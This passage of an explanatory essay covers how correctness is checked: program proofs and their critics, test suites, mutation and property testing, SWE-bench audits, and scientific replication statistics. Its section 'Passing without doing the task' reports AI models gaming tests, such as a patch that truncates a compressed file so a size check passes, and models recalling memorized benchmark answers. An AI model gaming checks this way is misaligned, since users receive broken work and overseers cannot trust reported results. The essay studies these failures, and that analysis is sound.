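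By August 2026 the team had proved that the new code never behaves unpredictably, most of which follows from using Rust. The code goes through the data once to count how much space it needs and again to fill that space. They had also proved that the first pass never counts too little, the mistake that had caused the second memory error. They hadn't yet proved that the code never stops with an error on valid input. One of the AI provers also refuted a formula that the team had thought was obviously true, by finding a case in which a running total could become too large.

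The project also found a mistake that no comparison of the two versions could reveal, because both contained it. The code calculates the size of a video frame by multiplying its width, height and bits per pixel. For some inputs the product is too large for the space allotted to it, so it wraps around, and the recorded size can even be zero. People noticed this only when they looked at the size itself instead of comparing the two versions' results. If the specification had been "do whatever the old code does", the team could have proved the new code correct even though it contained the mistake.

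Accounts like these show what is possible, but people rarely write them about failed projects, so we can't use them to estimate how often AI succeeds. Klaus is also describing her own company's product. A better test may come from Keystone, a British and Swiss project in which Donaldson and others plan to use AI to build proved software for running language models. He chose this target partly because its specification is short. A language model computes its next word by a fixed mathematical function, and the proof must show that a fast, complicated program computes the same function.

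### The case against proving programs

Long before this, two famous papers argued that program proof was bound to fail. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through the social process around its proof. They argue that nobody would read or discuss a proof about a program, because such proofs are enormously long and contain no interesting ideas.

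They have several further objections, which don't depend on this view of mathematics:

- What people want from a program is informal, so the step from there to a formal specification can't itself be a proof.
- Real specifications are huge. The payroll of the French national railroad involved more than 3,000 pay rates, and over half of a typical commercial system consists of error messages and other parts that follow no neat theory.
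- Programs change constantly, and there is no reason to expect that proving a modified program correct is any easier than starting over.
- Engineers who believe that a system can't fail will leave out the safeguards. De Millo and colleagues call this the Titanic effect.

The 1979 paper *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* concludes that nobody will ever verify a system large and flexible enough for real work. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied at the time in a *Letter to the Editor*. In a later note on that letter, he says the paper made some excellent observations but presented a false choice between ignoring verification and believing its most naive supporters.

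seL4 and CompCert show that the prediction was wrong. De Millo and colleagues overlooked that nobody has to read a proof if a small program can check it. They did consider automatic verification, but they pictured a machine that would also have to find the proof, and they thought that trusting its verdict would be blind faith. Their guess about length was fairly close. They imagined a 20,000-line proof for a 300-line program, or about 67 lines of proof for every line of program, and seL4 needed about 27 for each line it covered.

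Their point about the informal step has held up completely. It applies to mathematics too, where formalizations can be unfaithful, but it matters more for software, where specifications are longer and fewer people have thought about them. The size of specifications is probably also the main reason the successes are kernels, compilers and compression libraries, since what these programs should do can be stated much more briefly than how they do it. A specification of the French railroad's payroll would have to list all 3,000 rates, and a mistake in the list would be just as bad as a mistake in the program.

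The record on updating proofs when programs change is mixed. According to Donaldson, adding one new feature to seL4 took about a person-year of work on the proof. That is a lot for one feature, but the original proof had taken 11 person-years, not counting the reusable tools, so the team didn't have to start over. Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* reports that the team has since extended the proof to more types of processor and many new features. Donaldson expects the objection to lose much of its force if AI can repair proofs whenever the code changes, and there is growing evidence that it can. Unlike the prime numbers, programs change, and for now a proof about a program remains valid only for the version it describes.

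The missing size check in lean-zip is the kind of bug De Millo and colleagues had in mind with the Titanic effect, but programs without any proofs often have bugs like this too.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different argument in 1988, based on the distinction between an algorithm, which is an abstract object, and a program running on a machine, which is a physical process. He argued that one can prove things about the algorithm, but what the machine will do is an empirical question, and no proof can make the answer certain. He concluded that trying to guarantee the reliability of programs would achieve little and might do harm. Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* summarizes Fetzer's paper and the angry debate that followed.

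In reply, Bevier, Smith and Young argued that a description reaching down to the individual logic gates leaves so little difference between the mathematics and the machine that the objection hardly matters. They also said that the aim was never certainty, only accurate predictions. The mathematician Richard Dudley compared this to astronomers predicting a satellite's orbit very accurately without claiming to have proved where it will be. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a shorter refutation. Every program provably meets a specification that is true no matter what happens, so proving programs correct can't be impossible. This refutes the literal claim, but such a specification is useless in practice because it permits everything.

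Fetzer was right about the distinction, and later bugs turned up where he would have expected them. CompCert's developers had left a limit out of their description of a processor, and Lean's runtime reserved far too little memory when a program requested almost 2<sup>64</sup> bytes. Proofs can be extended to cover more of the system. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe a proof that seL4's machine code behaves as its C code specifies, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But one still has to trust the processor, and even a proof about its design wouldn't rule out a faulty chip.

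However, his conclusion that there is little to gain doesn't follow, and the evidence is against it. Proof removed nearly all the errors from the parts it covered and left much less to test. Fetzer later insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics, which is roughly the solution Barwise proposed. If so, the two sides disagreed less about what a proof can do than about how advocates of verification had advertised it.

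Barwise thought both sides were neglecting a bigger problem. Many so-called bugs are situations the designers never imagined, such as a user doing something odd. Proving that a whole system does its job would require a mathematical description of its users and the world around it. For an air traffic control system, that would include what the controllers believe about the software and what they are likely to do under pressure. He wrote that modeling the computer or the solar system is easy by comparison.

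## Test suites as partial specifications

Very few programs come with a proof of correctness. Programmers check the rest by testing, which means running a program on some inputs and comparing the results with the ones they expect. A *test suite*, which is a collection of such tests, is a partial specification because it specifies the correct output for only finitely many inputs.

### A wrong function that passes its tests

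The following Python function should return the largest number in a list. The last three lines are its test suite, and each stops the program with an error if its two sides differ.

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best

assert largest([3, 1, 2]) == 3
assert largest([5]) == 5
assert largest([2, 7, 7, 4]) == 7
```

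The function goes through the list and keeps the largest number so far in `best`. It passes all three tests, which sensibly cover an ordinary list, a list with a single number, and a list in which the largest number occurs twice. But for the list −4, −2, −9 it returns 0, which isn't in the list, because `best` starts at 0 and no negative number is greater than that. Starting `best` at the first number in the list would fix the bug.

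One more test would have caught this, but no suite can include every input. There are about 10<sup>96</sup> possible lists of ten 32-bit numbers alone, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### Where the expected results come from

A tester can easily check whether a program has found the largest of 3, 1 and 2. It is harder to check a program that predicts how air will flow around a new wing, because nobody knows the right output in advance. Testers call the difficulty of telling right outputs from wrong ones the *test oracle problem*. Barr and colleagues point out that researchers have made great progress in generating test inputs automatically, but much less in judging the outputs.

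They sorted 694 publications on the problem, from 1978 to 2012, by where the verdict comes from. The largest group, with 317, assumes a formal specification, which most programmers don't have. Another 245 derive the verdict from something else, such as an earlier version of the program, its documentation or a known relationship between outputs. For example, adding 10 to every number in a list should raise the largest by 10. The function above returns 0 for −4, −2, −9 and 8 for 6, 8, 1, which is the same list with 10 added to each number. At least one of these results must be wrong, and nobody had to work out the correct answers to find that out. A further 76 rely on signs of failure that apply to almost any program, such as a crash. In the remaining 56, a person has to check the output, and the research is about reducing that work.

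Programmers sometimes avoid the problem by running the program and recording its current outputs as the expected ones. This guards against accidental changes, but it also records existing bugs as correct. If someone later fixed `largest`, a test would fail because the recorded output for −4, −2, −9 would be 0. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger in software that repairs programs by generating changes, or *patches*, until one passes the tests. It also mentions early repair experiments on the programming language PHP, in which the patched PHP interpreter helped determine whether it passed its own tests.

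### How programmers look for missing tests

*Code coverage* is the share of a program's lines, or of its branches, that the tests run, so it can reveal untested code. But the three tests of `largest` have 100% coverage, since they run every line and both outcomes of the `if`, and they still miss the bug. A test can also run code without checking what it does, and that code still counts as covered. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 changes to test files by five AI coding agents and found that 80.2% contained weak explicit checks or none. He classified the checks by their form, so some of these tests may still catch bugs, for example by crashing.

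*Mutation testing* measures how well a test suite detects errors. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on them. If a test fails, the suite has "killed" that mutant. Changing `>` to `<` in `largest` makes it return 0 for 3, 1, 2, so the first test kills this mutant. But if the tool changes the starting value from 0 to −1, all three tests still pass. The two versions differ only on lists of negative numbers and on the empty list, so a programmer looking for a test that separates them would soon discover the bug. Other mutants waste the programmer's time because no test can kill them. For example, changing `>` to `>=` never affects the result. Mutation testing is also poor at revealing requirements that the programmer forgot, since the program has no code for those requirements that the tool could change.

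*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* (2026) compared tests by Anthropic's Claude with tests by people, using the share of mutants killed. Its conclusion sounds much more favorable than Banik's, but the study covers only a few projects, and for one of them nobody knows how much people guided or rewrote the tests.

In *property-based testing*, the programmer states a property that must hold for every input, and a tool searches hundreds of random inputs for an exception. For `largest`, the property might be that the result occurs in the list and that no number in the list exceeds it. If each random number has an even chance of being negative, one in 32 lists of five numbers is entirely negative, so a few hundred lists would almost certainly expose the bug. With lists of 50 numbers, the tool would practically never generate an entirely negative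 list. The property can also be too weak. If it required only that no number in the list exceed the result, the faulty function would always pass.

*Differential testing*, the method that exposed the compiler bugs, looks for differences between programs that should do the same thing. Nobody has to supply the right answers, but the method misses mistakes that the programs share, such as the wrong frame size in the webcam code. A difference also doesn't show which program is wrong, or whether either is. In a study that Wu and colleagues describe, researchers compared 877 AI patches that had passed a benchmark's tests with the human developers' patches and found suspicious differences in 260. They examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They could not decide about the other 51, often because it was unclear what the program should have done.

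*Fuzzing*, the random testing that an AI agent tried on lean-zip, usually checks only for crashes and memory errors. In one of the repair studies that Wu and colleagues cover, checking for these rejected 321 of 427 patches that had passed the original tests but that researchers considered wrong. But this kind of fuzzing would never find the bug in `largest`, because returning 0 doesn't cause a crash or a memory error.

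The most direct way to judge a test suite is to try it on many right and wrong programs. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) does this for tests that AI models write in response to a bug report. The best system wrote tests that failed on the original program and passed on the developers' repair for 59% of the tasks. Its tests also accepted every right patch in the sample and rejected every wrong one for only 9% of the tasks. However, the labels "right" and "wrong" come from the benchmarks' official tests, which are sometimes wrong too.

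### What 3,000 passes prove

Suppose a program passes *n* tests drawn at random from its real use and fails none. If it failed on a share *p* of all uses, it would pass all *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest *p* for which this probability is still at least 5% follows from

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*. After *n* passes and no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons reading reports of zero complications. A surgeon who has had no complications in 100 operations can rule out only rates above about 3%.

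With *n* = 3,000, the limit is 0.1%. A program that failed once in 1,000 uses would have only a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 random tests. That limit may not be good enough, because a program used a million times a day with a failure rate just under it would still fail almost a thousand times a day.

The rule doesn't apply to most test suites, because programmers pick the tests by hand. Testing `largest` on three thousand lists of positive numbers wouldn't show how it treats negative ones. Good testers choose awkward inputs, so passing their tests may be better evidence than passing random ones, but there is no general way to express that evidence as a percentage.

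Even a random sample of inputs tests a program only for the use the sample came from. If `largest` passed on 3,000 random lists of a shop's prices and a weather service then used it for winter temperatures in Siberia, it would be wrong almost every time. Attackers are an extreme case, since they search for inputs that make a program fail.

The rule is also unreliable when someone has selected the program because it passed, since repeated attempts make false passes more likely. Suppose an AI model writes 1,000 versions of a program, and each fails on a different 0.2% of uses, twice the limit. Any one version has about a 0.25% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, but the chance that at least one version does is over 90%. Whoever picks that version and applies the rule will wrongly conclude that its failure rate is below 0.1%. To avoid this error, the chosen program has to be tested again on inputs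 that played no part in the choice.

Revising a program until it passes its tests has a similar effect. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed a set of AI-written tests, but 50 of these failed a second set that the researchers had kept hidden. After the model revised its patches in response to the visible tests, 251 passed them, and 64 of these failed the hidden tests. The revisions helped somewhat, as the number of patches that passed both sets rose from 179 to 187. But of the 22 additional patches that passed the visible tests, 14 failed the hidden ones, a much higher share than among the original 229. The results for GPT-4o were nearly the same, though both models are now old.

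### Wrong patches that pass

In 2023 the EvalPlus project showed that the tests in HumanEval were too weak. It used a language model to write new inputs, altered them to get many more, removed those that violated a problem's preconditions, and took the expected outputs from a reference solution. Some programs that had passed the original tests failed the larger suites.

Newer benchmarks use real software instead of short exercises. SWE-bench, released the same year, takes reported problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the problem description and the code from before the repair, but not the tests. Its patch has to pass tests that the old code fails, to check that it solves the problem, and tests that the old code passes, to check that it broke nothing. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied patches that AI agents wrote to make programs faster and that projects had accepted.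 In 17 of 28 cases, the old, slow code also passed the tests that came with the patch, so passing them was no evidence of a speedup.

OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems and in 2024 published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. Four later audits checked patches that had passed its tests:

- Researchers ran all of a project's own tests instead of the benchmark's selection.
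- Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, had an AI agent read each task, look for requirements that the patch might violate and write tests for them. A test counted only if the reference solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the task required the behavior.
- *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes tests designed to reject plausible but wrong patches, which the researchers had generated on purpose.
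- METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, asked people who maintain the projects whether they would accept the patches.

| Second checker | Passing patches checked | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All of the project's tests | 877 | 7.8% |
| Tests written for each patch (TestJack) | 805 | 7.6% |
| Tests against planted errors (SWE-ABS) | 11,041 | 19.8% |
| Project maintainers (METR) | 265 | About half, after an adjustment |

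The patches come from different models, so the differences aren't entirely due to the checkers. Some of the rejections may also be mistakes. If each test always gives the same verdict on the same patch, adding tests can only shrink the set of patches that pass, so it can remove false passes but may add false rejections. SWE-ABS inspected its new tests before the main evaluation, found that some tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were tied to details of the reference patch, and revised or removed them.

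Sometimes the error is in the program that reads the test logs rather than in the tests. *UTBoost* (2025) describes another audit, in which fixing that program alone changed the verdicts on 79 SWE-bench Verified patches.

### What maintainers would accept

METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, wrote for 95 tasks. All but 31 of these had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, without being told which patches were human and which were AI.

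The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so a rejection doesn't prove that a patch is bad. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to be too strict with AI patches as with human ones.

Maintainers rejected some of these patches because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others because they had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first kind are false passes in the ordinary sense. The second kind meet the specification "fix this bug" but not "fix it in a way that we can maintain". The tests check only whether the bug is fixed, but a company that wants to use the patches also needs to be able to maintain them.

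METR also used the results to estimate the length of task that a model completes half of the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when solutions were graded by the tests and 8 minutes when they were graded by the maintainers. METR considers the large gap robust but the exact values uncertain, because most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length.

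The study doesn't show that AI can't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually get comments and revise their work. METR also expects better instructions to fix many of the style problems. The models are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better.

Maintainers may be even stricter when they know that a patch comes from an AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed code reviewers about changes that had already passed automatic checks. When the change reorganized code without altering what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept it without further explanation from an AI than from a person, and 21 were more willing. The survey found no evidence that experience made a difference. Distrust of AI is unlikely to explain METR's result, since its reviewers weren't told who wrote the patches, though some may have guessed.

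### Right patches that fail

The best scores on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark explained the slow progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems had tests that reject correct solutions, or descriptions that didn't match the tests.

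In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so an otherwise correct patch that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that wasn't in the description. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a patch that fixed three bugs, so a model that fixes only the described bug fails.

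OpenAI chose problems that were likely to be flawed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems it found make up about 16% of the 500, and there may be more among the 362 it didn't audit.

METR's study seems to contradict this. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem. But METR counted a rejection as false only if a maintainer would have accepted the patch, so a correct patch with poor style didn't count. The samples also differ, and neither was random. Problems that a strong model fails repeatedly are more likely to have faulty tests than problems that a weak model fails, because a weak model writes many wrong patches.

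Models can pass such tests if they have seen the answers. One problem requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly mention. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's later release notes. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for at least some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

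OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter marked 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers examined each suspicious task, and they judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

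"Broken" includes errors in both directions, so the 30% isn't a false-rejection rate. It covers overly strict tests and missing or misleading instructions, but also tests that accept incomplete solutions, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Models can also pass some broken tasks. One model scored 80.3%, more than the 70% it could have reached on the other tasks alone. It must have passed at least a quarter of the broken tasks, whether because the tests were weak or because it guessed the missing requirements or remembered the original patch.

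OpenAI conducted both audits, and it has an interest in blaming the benchmark for its models' remaining failures. But it also reported evidence that models had memorized answers, which makes their scores less impressive. Readers can also check the published examples.

### Passing without doing the task

Models rewarded in training for passing tests sometimes learn to pass them without doing the task. One crude way is to write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs.

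Yao and colleagues give a subtler example from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. One task involved saving compressed snapshots of a program's state, and the official test checked only that one compressed file was smaller than another. A model's patch cut the end off the first file whenever it was too long, with the comment "Just force it to be strictly smaller if possible". The truncated file passed the test, but nobody could decompress it. A test that decompressed the file would have caught this.

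Across five benchmarks, TestJack found that 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts by recent models violated the task's requirements. These violations include simple oversights as well as gaming. The rate was 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, even though DeepSWE's tests were written from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of older benchmarks. Longer tasks have more requirements that a test suite can miss.

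AI agents made these judgments, and the totals depend heavily on the procedure. Yao and colleagues also tried a version that takes less work because it reuses each new test on every other attempt at the same task. On three of the benchmarks, it rejected 1,863 attempts. The full version rejected 1,265, and it also rejected only about half of the same 1,863 attempts. They attribute the disagreement mainly to task descriptions that leave open what the program has to do.

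## Experiments and replication as checks on empirical claims

An experiment tests a claim on some of the cases it covers, much as a test suite runs a program on some of its possible inputs. Experiments usually cover far fewer cases than test suites, because they need rats, patients or volunteers rather than a second of computing. Statisticians can calculate how often chance alone will lead to a wrong conclusion, but they have no formula for the mistakes people make in designing, running and reporting an experiment.

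### From hypothesis to replication

Suppose a team of biologists suspects that a plant extract reduces anxiety. The claim might go through six steps:

1. The hypothesis is that the extract makes rats less anxious.
2. The team derives a prediction about something it can observe. Many laboratories use the elevated plus maze, a raised cross-shaped platform with walls along two of its four arms. Anxious rats tend to stay between the walls, so rats that receive the extract should spend more time on the open arms than rats that receive only water.
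3. The team divides its rats at random into two groups, doses them, and times each rat in the maze.
4. The treated rats average 80 seconds on the open arms and the others 60. Since rats differ anyway, the team calculates how often a difference at least this large would occur if the extract did nothing. This probability is the *p-value*. By convention, a result is *statistically significant* if the p-value is below 0.05.
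5. The team publishes the result. A few reviewers read the manuscript first, but they normally don't repeat the experiment.
6. Another laboratory repeats the experiment with new rats. This is a *replication*.

The statistical test in step 4 can detect an effect that isn't there or miss one that is. The *significance level* is the probability of a positive result when there is no effect, usually 5%. *Statistical power* is the probability of a positive result when there is an effect of a given size. The standard deviation measures how much individual rats differ. If the extract raises the average by half a standard deviation, the power is about 20% with 11 rats per group and about 80% with 64.

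### What a failed prediction refutes

If the treated rats spend no more time on the open arms than the others, the extract may not work. But the supplier may also have sent a weak batch, or the lights may have been so bright that no rat would leave the walls. The prediction *P* follows from the hypothesis *H* only together with auxiliary assumptions, *A*<sub>1</sub> to *A*<sub>n</sub>:

$$(H \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \Rightarrow P$$

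If *P* is false, at least one item on the left is false, but logic alone doesn't determine which. This is the Duhem–Quine thesis, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine.

Astronomers have faced this problem twice. In the 1840s, Uranus was not where Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Astronomers kept the theory but gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations put it. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, and some astronomers again proposed an unseen planet. Nobody found one, and in 1915 Einstein explained the deviation with a new theory of gravity.

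In practice, scientists can test many of the assumptions separately. The biologists could measure the extract in the rats' blood, or give a third group an established anti-anxiety drug. If that drug makes no difference either, something is probably wrong with the setup.

A successful prediction is open to doubt for a similar reason. An extract that made rats restless rather than less anxious might also drive them onto the open arms of the maze, and every laboratory that repeated the experiment would get the same result. Errington, Mathur and colleagues point out in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (2021) that a finding can be both replicable and invalid.

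### How often a positive result is right

A significance level of 5% doesn't mean that 5% of positive results are wrong. That share also depends on the power and on how many of the tested hypotheses are true. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied what is in effect the formula for accepted outputs, with power as the true-pass rate and the significance level as the false-pass rate. Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true:

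| | 80% power | 20% power |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses with a positive result | 80 | 20 |
| False hypotheses with a positive result | 45 | 45 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 64% | 31% |
| The same share after one successful replication at 80% power | 97% | 88% |
| The same share without replication, but with 10% bias | 39% | 18% |

The 45 false positives are 5% of the 900 false hypotheses. Low power doesn't add false positives, but it removes most of the true ones, so a positive result from a small study is less trustworthy than the same result from a large one.

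Replication helps because it removes far more false findings than true ones. If independent teams repeat the 125 positive studies in the first column at 80% power, 64 of the 80 true findings replicate, but only about 2 of the 45 false ones do. So about 97% of the findings that replicate are true.

When true hypotheses are rarer, a single study provides very little evidence. Ioannidis gives the example of testing 100,000 gene variants for a link to schizophrenia when about ten are truly linked. At 60% power, the study finds six of the ten, along with about 5,000 false links, so a positive result has about a 0.1% chance of being right. For a time, research on genes and disease did produce many unreliable results. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of 166 reported links that had each been studied at least three times. Only six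 had replicated consistently.

The last row of the table adds bias. Ioannidis defines *u* as the proportion of would-be negative results that researchers report as positive. They may leave out rats that behaved oddly, or measure several outcomes and report only the best one. If the extract does nothing and the team measures six independent outcomes, the chance that at least one is significant is 26%. With *u* at 10%, 2 of the 20 true effects that the studies missed are reported as positive, but so are about 85 of the 855 correct negatives. The share of positive results that are right falls from 64% to 39%.

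Selective reporting weakens replication too. A successful unbiased replication would raise the 39% chance that a finding is true to 91%, but one with the same 10% bias would raise it only to 78%. Hiding failed attempts has a similar effect. Suppose ten laboratories try to replicate a finding and readers hear only that somebody succeeded. A false finding has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so the news raises the 64% chance that the finding is true to 82%, rather than the 97% that would follow if a single laboratory had tried and succeeded. Moonesinghe and colleagues therefore argue that replication works only with full and unselective reporting.

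### Objections to the argument

Goodman and Greenland (2007) agree that more published claims are false than many people suspect, but they deny that Ioannidis has proved that most are. They object that his calculation treats all significant results alike, although a p-value of 0.001 is much stronger evidence than one of 0.04. They also find his bias term, *u*, circular. If *u* is 10% and 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, even studies so large that chance plays no role would report all 100 true effects and 90 of the 900 false ones, so only 53% of the positive results would be right. In Ioannidis's examples, findings are probably true only for the kinds of study to which he had given at least even odds beforehand.

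In his reply, Ioannidis (2007) points out that his equations work with any p-value and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. He adds that even without bias, positive results are probably more often false than true in most research other than large randomized trials. This depends on the base rate, the share of tested hypotheses that are true. Without bias, a positive result is more likely true than false if the base rate is above about 6% at 80% power, or above 20% at 20% power. Wren (2005), in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, had already objected that nobody can know base rates in advance.

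Researchers also dispute Ioannidis's claim that findings are less reliable in "hot" fields, where many teams study the same question. If ten teams test each of the 1,000 hypotheses at 80% power, at least one team gets a positive result for nearly all of the 100 true hypotheses and for 361 of the false ones. Someone who hears only that a team has found an effect should therefore give it a 22% chance of being real. Goodman and Greenland reply that the share of individual positive results that are right doesn't change, and it is still 64%. Both calculations are correct, but Ioannidis's applies only to readers who don't hear about the other nine teams.

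The model also treats every hypothesis as either true or false. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* examines this simplification. Few treatments have an effect of exactly zero. If an extract calms rats by an amount too small to matter, it is unclear whether a paper reporting a large effect is a false positive or a true positive that overstates the effect.

In *Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true*, Jager and Leek (2013) tried to measure the rate of false positives instead of assuming it. They collected the p-values from the abstracts of all 77,430 papers that five leading medical journals had published between 2000 and 2010. True effects tend to produce very small p-values, while the p-values of false positives are spread evenly below 0.05. Jager and Leek used this difference to estimate that 14% of the reported results were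 false positives. *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals* (2023) calls this the most promising attempt up to then, but notes limitations and adds a correction for the selection of significant results. The 14% estimate doesn't necessarily contradict Ioannidis. His model gives an error rate of about 15% for good randomized trials of treatments with an even chance of working, and leading medical journals publish many such trials.

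### The large replication projects

Other researchers have repeated many published studies. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports replications of 100 psychology studies from three leading journals, nearly all from 2008. The teams used the original materials where they could and asked the original authors to comment on the replication plans. SCORE, a program of the American military research agency DARPA, later covered fields from economics to education. Its replication paper, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), tests 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals.

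Laboratory experiments were harder to repeat. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential cancer biology papers and completed 50, from 23 papers. One obstacle was that the data needed to calculate the size of the original effects were public for only 4 of the 193 experiments.

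The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative chose 60 simpler experiments by Brazilian researchers, some of which used the elevated plus maze, and assigned each to three laboratories without telling them the original results. The laboratories completed 143 of the 180 planned replications. A committee that didn't know the outcomes then excluded 53 of these, for example because a laboratory had departed from its plan or used too few animals. That left 45 experiments with at least one valid replication.

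The table compares the projects on three measures of success. The last two measures cover fewer cases in some projects, and the Brazilian project uses a wider kind of interval that allows for differences between laboratories.

| Project | Sample | Significant in the same direction | Original effect inside the replication's 95% interval | Significant when original and replication are combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
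| Psychology | 100 studies | 36% | 47% | 68% |
| Cancer biology | 97 positive effects | 43% | 18% | 62% |
| SCORE | 164 papers | 49% | 29% | 75% |
| Brazil | 45 experiments | 20% | 44% | Not used |

*Making sense of replications* (Nosek and Errington, 2017) asks what qualifies as the "same" result, and the table shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose an original study found a correlation of 0.4 and a much larger replication finds 0.2, with an interval from 0.1 to 0.3. The replication succeeds on the first measure because the effect is significant again. It fails on the second because 0.4 is outside the interval, and an even larger replication would have a narrower interval and be even more likely to fail. It succeeds on the third partly because that measure counts the original result as evidence, even though that result is the one in doubt.

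SCORE used 13 measures of replication success, which gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The Brazilian team combined different measures with different ways of selecting and analyzing the experiments, and got rates from 0% to 78%, with a median of 25%. A single replication rate for a field therefore means little unless readers know how success was defined.

All four projects found much smaller effects than the original studies did. The average correlation in psychology fell from 0.40 to 0.20, and the median in SCORE from 0.25 to 0.10. In cancer biology, the median effect was 85% smaller. Effects would shrink somewhat even if all researchers were honest, because journals mostly publish significant results. With 11 rats per group, a difference has to be about 0.9 standard deviations to be significant. If the extract's true effect is 0.5 standard deviations, every significant result from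 a study with that few rats will greatly exaggerate it.

Exaggeration also affects how to interpret failed replications. Errington and colleagues calculate that 87% of their replications should have been significant if the original results had been accurate, compared with the 43% they observed. But replicators choose their sample sizes to detect the published effect, so a replication may easily miss a real effect that is much smaller.

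### Whether to blame the original or the replication

The Duhem–Quine problem arises again when a replication fails, because the replicators also rely on auxiliary assumptions. The SCORE paper gives the example of an American study from 2009 that showed participants material about President Obama. Somebody repeating it now has to choose between Obama, the current president, and the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which features of the original study matter to the claim, and the original authors may not have said which ones do.

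Replications can go wrong too. In Brazil, 95% of the replications departed from their written plan in some way, often because cells or animals didn't behave as expected. The team also had to correct the data from 26 replications after finding errors in how it had compiled them. But several laboratories repeated the same experiment, so the team could compare their results. The replications differed somewhat more from the original results than from each other, which suggests that part of the problem lies in the published papers.

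In SCORE, replications of almost 10% of the papers found a significant effect with a pattern opposite to the original. If there were no real effects, chance would produce this only about 2.5% of the time. Some of these effects may differ between settings, or either the original study or the replication may have had a systematic flaw.

Karolinska Institutet's *Half of social science results cannot be replicated* (2026) puts SCORE's result too strongly. Researchers tried to replicate most of the claims only once, and many used existing data instead of running new experiments. One failed attempt is a reason to doubt a claim and test it again.

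Empirical claims lack several features that make formal mathematics easy to check. Like a theorem, an empirical claim is short compared with its evidence, but it is rarely complete because it doesn't list all the conditions under which it holds. Researchers can fix the rules in advance by *preregistering* a study, which means publishing the plan before collecting the data. All the Brazilian replications were preregistered, yet most still departed from their plans, and people had to judge which departures mattered. Researchers can make the statistical analysis mechanical and exactly repeatable, but not the experiment. As in mathematics, a result shouldn't count for more because its author is famous, but it may depend on a technician's skill. Some results hold for centuries, but a finding about voters may stop being true when the voters change.

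### What checking costs

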